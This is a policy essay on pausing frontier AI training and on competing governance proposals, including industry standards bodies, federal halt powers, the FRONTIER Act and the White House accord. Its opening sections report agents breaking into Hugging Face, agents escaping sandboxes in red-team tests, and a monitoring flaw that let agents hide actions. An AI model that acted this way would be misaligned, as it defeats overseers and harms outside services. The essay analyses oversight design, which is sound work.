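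OpenAI's summer pause had two causes. The company had learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and four other services, Fortune (2026) reported in August. It also had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its own safety framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI says its new safeguards were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

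The September pause covered more work and produced better evidence. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open the possibility of routes that take more effort.

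OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed, so outsiders who thought it premature could object only after the fact. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Their review took place before the September incident and gave them no say over the restart.

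Anthropic's November delay is even harder to check from outside because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. The critic still believes the company did move something, because its share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to confirm the dates.

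UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports from the notes to Amodei's essay that smaller internal research projects continue during the delay and will recover part of the lost time. Alaga and Schuett had warned that if researchers keep improving their methods while the large runs are idle, the improvements may combine into a sudden jump when training resumes. But Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related work, which should make such a jump smaller.

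### Calls to slow everyone down

Each of these halts applied to one company. The chief executives who called for a slower pace in September want their rivals to slow down too. In theory, any of them could have slowed down alone at any time, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to a joint effort.

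Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He expects great benefits from AI, believes developers can build it safely if they go slowly enough, and thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He proposes a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. According to Tech Trenches, every frontier developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

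OpenAI's own proposal, published the same day, would limit how far superintelligence (AI more capable than people) may exceed human abilities, and would relax those limits as safety improves. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and partly on other evaluations. Perplexity is easy to compare, but it may miss dangers that come from later training, when a model learns to use tools and pursue long tasks.

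Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, asks for much more. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about time, because he thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, whereas he reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

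The length of a halt determines who has to take part. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week halt by every American developer would use up between a ninth and a quarter of that lead. A three-year halt would last several times longer than the lead, so it would need China's agreement, probably in a treaty.

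In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought fears of China catching up were exaggerated, because they expected pauses to be short, American export controls to limit China's supply of chips, and Chinese companies to have less incentive to build frontier language models. The last reason is now weak, since TechCentral describes DeepSeek and Zhipu as closing in on the frontier. The other two still support short pauses.

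### How many people should have to agree

A shared body could let any one of its members order a halt, or require several to agree. Suppose there are five independent holders of the halt power. When a model is safe, each of them wrongly calls for a halt with probability 0.05. When a model is dangerous, each correctly calls for one with probability 0.6. The binomial formula gives the chance that at least k of n holders call for a halt:

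P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), where the sum runs from i = k to i = n.

Here p is the chance that a single holder calls for a halt, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n. If one call is enough, the chance of a halt is 1 minus the chance that nobody calls. For a safe model, the chance that nobody calls is 0.95^5, or 77.4%, so the chance of a false halt is 22.6%.

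| Calls needed out of five | False halts when the model is safe | Halts when the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22.6% | 99.0% |
| Two | 2.3% | 91.3% |
| Three | 0.12% | 68.3% |
| Four | 0.003% | 33.7% |
| Five | 0.00003% | 7.8% |

Requiring all five to agree almost eliminates false halts but misses more than nine dangerous models in ten. The choice among the other rules depends on how common dangerous models are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose two models in every 100 are dangerous. Lowering the requirement from three calls to two adds about two false halts per 100 models and catches about 0.5 more dangerous ones. That is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is at least five times as bad as a false halt. Lowering it to one call adds another 20 false halts and catches only 0.15 more dangerous models, so a miss would have to be about 130 times as bad as a false halt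 to justify it.

Failing to halt a model that could help someone start an epidemic could easily do 130 times as much harm as a two-week delay. That is probably not true of a model that might leak some customer records, so a shared body could use different voting rules for different dangers.

The calculation assumes that the holders make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely for two reasons. The first is that only a few organisations can evaluate frontier models, so several holders may rely on the same report. Suppose all five holders copy one tester's verdict half the time and judge separately the other half, and the tester is no more accurate than they are. If a halt takes three calls, false halts rise from 0.12% to 2.6%. If it takes one call, the chance of stopping a dangerous model falls from 99.0% to 79.5%. If the holders always copy the tester, every rule gives 5% false halts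 and 60% detection, so five holders are no better than one. In that case, adding a second team with its own tests would help more than adding a sixth holder.

Shared commercial interest can do more damage. Suppose three of the five holders are developers who would all have to pause, and all three refuse to call a halt whenever it threatens their launches. The other two can't make the three calls a majority requires, so majority voting stops no dangerous models. If one call is enough, those two still stop 84% of them.

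When a halt would affect only one company, its rivals instead have an incentive to call for one. If four competitors each raise a false alarm with probability 0.2, and the fifth holder of the power does so with probability 0.05, a rule that lets any one of them order a halt would stop 61% of safe models. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and whistleblower protection as safeguards against such tactics. A simpler precaution is to let developers supply evidence but not vote.

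### Why stopping and proceeding differ

In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named a related problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each estimates its value with some error. Whoever overestimates it most is the most likely to act. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that one of them will overestimate the value enough to act when they shouldn't, even if all of them are careful.

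When each developer can release a dangerous capability on its own, a halt takes effect only if all of them agree to it. Suppose five developers have models with the same dangerous ability, and each independently recognises the danger with probability 0.6. All five hold back only 7.8% of the time, and otherwise at least one goes ahead.

Letting any one holder order a halt reverses the problem, because the most worried holder then decides. A mistaken halt is usually less serious than a mistaken release, because people can lift a halt but can't retrieve published weights or undo an epidemic. A halt can still do permanent harm, for example if a careful developer loses its market to a careless one, or if a delay holds up a medical discovery. Frequent false alarms may also lead people to ignore a real one. And if nobody can lift a halt, it may be as hard to correct as a release.

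The curse also applies to restarts. If any one of the five holders can lift a halt, the most optimistic one decides, and a justified halt survives only if all five support it. With the same probability of 0.6, it survives 7.8% of the time. A rule that lets one holder stop work should therefore require more than one to restart it.

### Making a short halt easy and a long one hard

One way to use this difference is to let any single holder order a halt of, say, 14 days, and require three of the five to extend it. False halts would still affect 22.6% of safe models, but the average delay across all safe models would be about three days, compared with about 20 if a single holder could impose a 90-day halt.

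The weakness appears when the 14 days run out. If the holders know no more than they did at the start, at least three of them will vote to extend a justified halt only 68.3% of the time, and the rest of the dangerous models will return to operation. If an investigation raises each holder's chance of recognising danger from 0.6 to 0.8, the figure rises to 94.2%. So the rule works well only if the holders learn more during the short halt. The developer has most of the evidence and could wait for the halt to expire, which is a good reason to pause the 14-day count while it withholds records. A holder also should not be able to order another 14 days on the same evidence, because short halts could otherwise be repeated indefinitely.

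A fixed deadline suits some dangers much better than others. OpenAI's September pause suggests that two weeks can be enough to find and repair faults in containment, although nobody outside the company had confirmed that the repairs were sufficient. Anthropic expects to need at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Laboratory trials of biological risk can take longer than the gap between models.

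What happens at the deadline can depend on what triggered the halt. A halt based on one person's judgment should expire unless others confirm it, since that person may be wrong. A halt that follows a failed threshold test should continue until the model passes the stricter restart test, because the developer already has a measured danger to address. In both cases, someone other than the person who ordered the halt should decide whether it continues. Anthropic did not have that protection in June, nor did the public when OpenAI restarted in October.

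### The technical means to stop

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a workshop paper that calls its ideas preliminary, suggests that governments could build the capacity for a coordinated halt before they need it. To stop training, an authority has to know which groups of chips are running it and be able to cut off access to them. Alaga and Schuett propose that cloud companies could write the right to cut off access into their contracts. To stop internal use, the developer must be able to find and shut down every running agent, including any that has escaped. It also has to protect the halted model against theft, or someone else could run it.

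An inspector then needs a way to confirm that the developer has complied. One method is to compare hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the model's weights, to check that the model in use is the one that passed the test. This comparison doesn't reveal a second model running somewhere else, so the inspector also needs records of how the developer uses its chips.

More precise controls allow narrower halts. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, but everyone lost access. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With such checks, Anthropic might have kept its American customers connected while it argued with the government.

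## Proposed American models: an industry body, a federal agency and licensed verifiers

When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had no published test to cite, and Anthropic had no set procedure for objecting. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. American companies, politicians and researchers have proposed alternatives to such improvised orders. Some want an industry body like the one that polices stockbrokers, some want a federal agency that can block a model, and others want private firms to check developers under a government licence. Every proposal has to specify who sets the standards, who verifies compliance, who can order a halt, who pays and who reviews the decisions.

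### How FINRA works

The usual model for an industry body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe it as an industry-funded, self-regulatory organisation that oversees brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own members. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA.

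FINRA writes detailed rules on matters such as how a broker must judge whether an investment suits a customer. It must file its rules with the SEC, which can reject new rules and rewrite existing ones. FINRA's examiners inspect firms' books, and its analysts watch trading for signs of fraud. If a firm breaks the rules, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it, and an expelled firm can no longer do most business with the public. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. Members' fees pay for most of this work.

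FINRA therefore has a version of all three powers, and a public agency can overrule it on each. The SEC's supervision also reduces the legal risk of cooperation between competitors. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that brokers' fixed commissions did not break antitrust law, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising those commissions. AI developers that agree to slow down together could face a similar antitrust challenge, so federal oversight might protect them as well as the public.

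The comparison with AI is weaker on membership size. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one without endangering its budget. An AI body might have half a dozen, each paying a large share of the costs, so expelling one could endanger its budget.

### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA. It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, with federal oversight either way. He told Axios that independent experts should hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive specialists and a lot of computing power. Hassabis wanted it running by the end of the year.

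The body would choose benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". The rules would cover foreign models and open ones, whose weights anyone can download, but would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities.

Most bills instead define a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it. Suppose a bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and a developer matches the best of them using half that number. The new model would fall outside the bill but inside Hassabis's scheme. The drawback of his scheme is that someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply. A developer that wants to avoid the rules can decline the tests or train its model to do badly on them. Hassabis expects the prestige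 of the "frontier" label to attract developers. That may work for a start-up looking for investors, but a secretive developer would have little reason to come forward.

At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily share each model up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or bypass safeguards. It would revise the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would initially help write the tests, but the body should eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Hassabis also wants developers to help fix critical flaws found after release.

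Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. This would give a testing service the power to halt releases, and would probably require an act of Congress. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or how a developer could appeal a failed test.

He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among Frontier Labs if the danger became serious enough. This may be its most important power, but he describes it in the least detail. To work, it would need a vote, a trigger, a way to confirm that every lab had slowed down, and a rule for speeding up again.

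Hassabis cites FINRA, but FINRA can inspect a firm's conduct at any time, whereas the body he proposes would mainly test products just before sale. It would only encourage good practice in areas such as internal security and staff vetting. A test just before sale might have come too late to prevent the July attack on Hugging Face.

Bernard Madoff's fraud shows how costly such a gap can be. He ran it in the part of his firm that managed clients' money. FINRA oversaw the firm's brokerage business but had no authority over money management. The SEC did have authority over money management, but it missed the fraud too.

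### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began meeting in July to discuss a common standards body, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said that he would welcome federal rules, but that the leading labs had to set up such a body even without government support. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September.

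Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Claims that it has already launched remain unconfirmed.

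The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, citing The Information, reports that the founders want to turn their existing safety promises into specific, testable standards. They had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. One argument for doing so is that the federal testing centre may lack the skills and money to test the most advanced models. The companies had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about becoming chief executive.

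A private body can start without waiting for Congress, and common tests would improve on each company designing its own. But this plan copies FINRA without an equivalent of the SEC, so no public agency would approve the authority's rules or hear appeals against its decisions. No law would make developers join, either. A founder that disliked a standard could leave, and would take a third of the budget with it if the three founders contribute equally. The founders have not announced what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

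The plan to certify auditors carries a risk because each developer already chooses its auditor under the White House accord. If the developers' association also decides which auditors are qualified, the companies will influence both the list and the choice from it. An independent board could reduce that risk, and Congress could later put the certification authority under federal supervision, as the companies first intended.

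### A federal agency that can block a model

The agency that Dario Amodei called for in June would resemble the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An aircraft maker cannot put a new design into commercial service until the FAA has certified it. The maker has to supply evidence that the design is safe, and the aircraft stays on the ground if the agency delays or does not respond.

A draft bill that Anthropic has since shown to members of Congress would instead let a developer release a model unless the government persuades a judge to stop it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which carries Reuters' summary of a Politico report from 16 October. The Commerce Department would make the request, and a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C. would decide. No other federal department, agency or official could suspend a model's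 development, release or internal use.

The government could ask for a halt only if a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. This list leaves out chemical weapons, which Anthropic's safety policy covers.

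Developers would have to test their models, disclose the results and have independent evaluators assess the models periodically. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. However, the false readings in Gujarat suggest that the hope of repeat business can be enough to distort an evaluator's findings.

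A judge would give a developer the independent hearing that Anthropic lacked in June, but the process would take time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days, so an evaluator could report a similar danger within the deadline and still be too late. The department would then have to prepare a case, and a judge without technical training would have to understand it. Courts can issue temporary orders within hours, but only if the government already has convincing evidence.

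The draft would also override some state laws, such as California's. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so the draft is consistent with that position only if it is strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives.

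OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed a federal testing centre with no power to halt a release. The centre would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release and could recommend safeguards. The developer would decide whether to go ahead, but would have to publish the findings and explain its response. The centre would also certify private assessors, who would periodically examine developers' internal use of their models and progress towards AI that improves itself.

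OpenAI wants a legal deadline for each federal evaluation. If the centre missed it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects developers from an indefinite wait, but a centre with $10 million a year might miss many deadlines, and each missed deadline would allow a model to be released unexamined. Under an FAA-style rule, the same shortage would delay releases. OpenAI recognises the problem and asks for the centre to receive the money, staff and secure computers before it takes on the new duties. OpenAI's November proposal for capability thresholds goes further.

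ARI would put the main standard-setting and verification powers in government. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and could never allow lower safety margins than in the previous cycle. Permanent teams would examine each developer, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. A senior official could immediately stop development, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This is probably the best of the proposed emergency procedures, because the official can act before the evidence is complete and a court must soon review it. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

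Some members of Congress want stronger measures. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until the country had a federal agency to protect the public from AI, even if no one had found a fault in a particular model.

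### Regulatory markets and Ball's opt-in scheme

A government that can't hire enough specialists could license private firms that can. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed this idea, which they call "regulatory markets". The government sets the required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients do not meet the outcomes.

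For example, one regulator might test every model before release, while another monitors models continuously afterward. If both keep break-ins below the government's limit, the government does not need to decide which method is better. A regulator loses its licence if its method is poor, and loses customers if its method is needlessly expensive.

This works less well for rare disasters. Suppose the government will accept a 0.1% chance of a disaster each year, and one regulator's clients run a 1% chance. That regulator would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a disaster, compared with 99% for one that met the limit, so a ten-year record would hardly distinguish them. The government would have to judge their methods instead, and so would need some of the expertise it hoped the regulators would provide.

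*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar but voluntary system. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, and a developer could choose to join one. The body would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) when customers misused its models.

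Ball prefers several bodies to a single regulator because they can try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. He would have them oversee companies rather than individual models, since developers change their models almost weekly. A body could then look at a company's internal use of its models, research practices and security. It could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

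The value of the offer depends on how much a developer expects to lose in lawsuits. Suppose joining and meeting the standard costs $25 million a year. A developer that expects $40 million a year in misuse claims gains by joining, while one that expects $10 million does better outside. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for what their customers do, both stay out. The scheme would tend to attract the developers facing the largest misuse claims, which is useful if the standard is demanding. If the standard is weak, those developers avoid their largest claims while the victims of misuse bear the losses.

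Ball's protection would not apply to a case like Hugging Face, because no customer misused the model. This limit is sensible, because a developer has more control over its own tests than over its customers' behaviour. But it also means the scheme gives developers little extra reason to prevent such accidents, although ordinary liability would remain. OpenAI rejects blanket legal protections in its June blueprint.

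### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill combines private verifiers with a federal power to halt. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors want national rules to replace differing state laws.

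The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a very large one, those figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. An under secretary in the Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may fall below the computation threshold, and only Congress could lower it to cover them again.

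**Standards.** A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The under secretary sets minimum requirements for these frameworks and reviews the requirements every year, but the developer chooses its own risk thresholds. The bill's overall test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That test could allow very dangerous models if they were useful enough. A model expected to bring $30 billion in benefits a year would pass easily even if it had a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $10 billion a year. Many legislators would refuse that risk, especially if the benefits went mainly to customers and shareholders.

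Every large developer must hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows its framework. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted records and talk to staff, but the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

Under the FRONTIER Act's version of a regulatory market, a very large developer must also hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. An organisation applying for a licence proposes its own tests and methods, which the under secretary must find adequate. ARI's case for having the government judge developers' frameworks and safeguards itself is stronger, because that judgment includes deciding how much risk is acceptable.

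The verifier reports at least every six months and must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which prevents the developer from editing it first. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do about any faults, and the verifier has another seven to say whether it thinks that is enough. The verifier must also file a new report within seven days if it finds that an earlier favourable one no longer holds. These duties cover internal use as well as release.

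A verifier cannot order repairs. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, such as refusing access or failing to respond, but no explicit fine for rejecting a recommendation. The under secretary's regulations could require corrective action in some cases.

The bill also gives verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over disasters they fail to prevent. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. Ball's proposal would instead protect the developer in certain cases. The bill's immunity may encourage new firms to enter the market, since one large claim could bankrupt them. But it also means that a careless verifier mainly risks losing its licence.

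Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict development, release or internal use. The act's financial and casualty thresholds match those reported for Anthropic's draft, but it covers more dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons and certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

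The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now or soon, even if the disaster itself is years away. The secretary could therefore act early, on evidence that a model gives terrorists substantial help. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly and require signs of an approaching attack. Congress should specify which reading it intends, because the scope of the halt power depends on it.

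According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary needs a new finding to renew it. A developer could therefore face 135 days of restrictions before any renewal. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed.

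Developers hire and pay their own auditors and verifiers. A developer subject to an order can ask for a rapid hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order. The developer can then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress receives a copy of every order. These protections would have addressed most of Anthropic's complaints about the June order.

This procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors presumably want to prevent another improvised order. But officials could perhaps still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping technology away from foreign competitors.

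The office that would run all this may be the weak point, a criticism that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes in its title. The bill provides for the under secretary in its list of definitions and requires three sets of regulations within 180 days. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of registering them, and the sponsors' summary mentions no other funding. Developers would not need a verifier until a year after the office first licensed one with room for clients. Even if the office licensed one as soon as the 180 days ended, verification might not begin until about 18 months after the bill became law.

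### State laws and the November revision

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are already law, and OpenAI's June blueprint treats their common requirements as a foundation for federal rules. The independent audits in the Illinois law resemble the FRONTIER Act's yearly check on whether a developer keeps its promises. The federal bill goes further by adding a separate verifier, who also assesses whether those promises are good enough.

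California has also considered two bills on private verifiers. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. Like Ball's proposal, it offered legal protection in exchange for oversight. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits required by state law, and to follow rules on their conduct. A public register makes it easier to trace a bad auditor, but enrolment is a weaker safeguard than a licence that depends on approved methods.

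| Measure | What a developer must do | Who approves the private checker | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Yearly audit if large; continuing assessment if very large | Commerce Department licenses verifiers, but not yearly auditors | One set of national rules |
| SB 813 (California, 2025 version) | Nothing, unless it wants certification | State attorney general | A defence against some lawsuits |
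| AB 1405 (California, 2025 version) | Use an enrolled auditor where state law requires an audit | State enrols auditors | No special protection |
| SB 315 (Illinois law) | Independent audits from 2028 | Developer hires the auditor | No special protection |

The original FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as its targets. States could still apply general laws, so California's public-nuisance case against OpenAI might survive. State attorneys general could also choose to receive federal reports and sue over violations. But states could no longer tighten the rules themselves if the federal government was slow to do so.

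By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less demanding. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for AI that helps build its successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not yet accepted the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

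The change to state powers makes the bill safer to pass, because a state can require more of developers if the federal standard turns out to be too weak or the new office too small. Developers would face different rules in different states, but a company that met the strictest rules would normally satisfy the others.

Any version Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress meets. Democrats will then control both chambers, and the original bill already has some Republican support. Crowell & Moring expects new bills on frontier safety but says divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

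### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September is the only one of these arrangements already in operation. Under its terms, each company should monitor its models during training and use, empower an internal team to check the work, submit to an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the process. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, counts 308 words in the document and notes that it uses "should" throughout. The accord names no auditors and sets no deadlines, and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

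AI Central argues that the companies already did most of this, and that any law based on the accord would mainly burden smaller competitors. If so, the accord changes little at the six companies. It might still be useful if it led them to follow comparable procedures, and dates make it easier to see whether they do.

The first dates came from a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, according to The Standard, which carries a Reuters report.

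| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from reaching computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

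The auditor may thus arrive a month before the standards it will use, and the committee date is only a target. Arriving early could help if the auditor points out weaknesses in the drafts, but a company that wants an easy audit can write its standards after learning what the auditor is likely to find.

The accord leaves all three powers with the companies. They write the standards, choose their own auditors, and decide whether to stop or resume work. A board committee can overrule a company's managers, which may matter in a crisis, but its members owe their duties to the company. No outside body has to approve the standards, and an auditor who finds a serious fault has no regulator to report it to under the accord.

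### The models compared

The FINRA row shows an existing regulator for comparison. The FRONTIER Act row describes the July text.

| Model | Who sets standards | Who verifies | Who can halt | Who pays | Who reviews decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | FINRA, subject to the SEC | FINRA's examiners | FINRA can suspend or expel firms | Mostly members' fees | The SEC, then federal courts |
| Hassabis's body | The body | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | The body, once passing its tests is mandatory | Mostly industry | Answerable to the US government; no appeal route specified |
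| Standards Authority | The authority | Undecided; it would certify auditors | No power announced | No arrangement announced | No government oversight |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Not reported | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request | Developers may pay evaluators | The court hears the case before any halt |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Congress and the federal testing centre | The centre and certified assessors | The developer | Congress funds the centre | The public sees the findings |
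| ARI's blueprint | A federal regulator | Government examiners, later with private verifiers | Senior officials, for 72 hours unless the government goes to court | Government funds its examiners; developers pay verifiers through a fund | Federal courts |
| Regulatory markets | Government sets outcomes; private regulators choose methods | Licensed private regulators | Depends on the powers government gives them | Developers | Government, through licences |
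| Ball's scheme | Competing private bodies | The same bodies | None; developers join for legal protection | Bodies compete partly on cost | Government oversees the bodies |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce sets minimum requirements; developers choose thresholds | Auditors and licensed verifiers | The commerce secretary | Developers pay auditors and verifiers | A hearing, then federal courts |
| White House accord | Each company | Its internal team and the auditor it hires | Each company | Each company | Its own board committee |

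## International models: certified states, inspectorates and joint projects

A federal law such as the FRONTIER Act would reach a Chinese developer mainly through its business in America. But models can do damage outside the country where they were trained, whether that is China, the United States or a country with no AI law. Several proposals would therefore move part of the authority over frontier developers from national governments to an international body. They differ in how much authority they would move, and in whether the body would supervise governments, inspect data centres or build the models itself.

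### Which powers need to rise above the state

*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a 2024 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives four factors for deciding which tasks belong at the international level: harm that crosses borders, regulatory arbitrage (moving work to wherever the rules are weakest), uneven capacity among governments, and interoperability (one country's rules and certificates working with another's).

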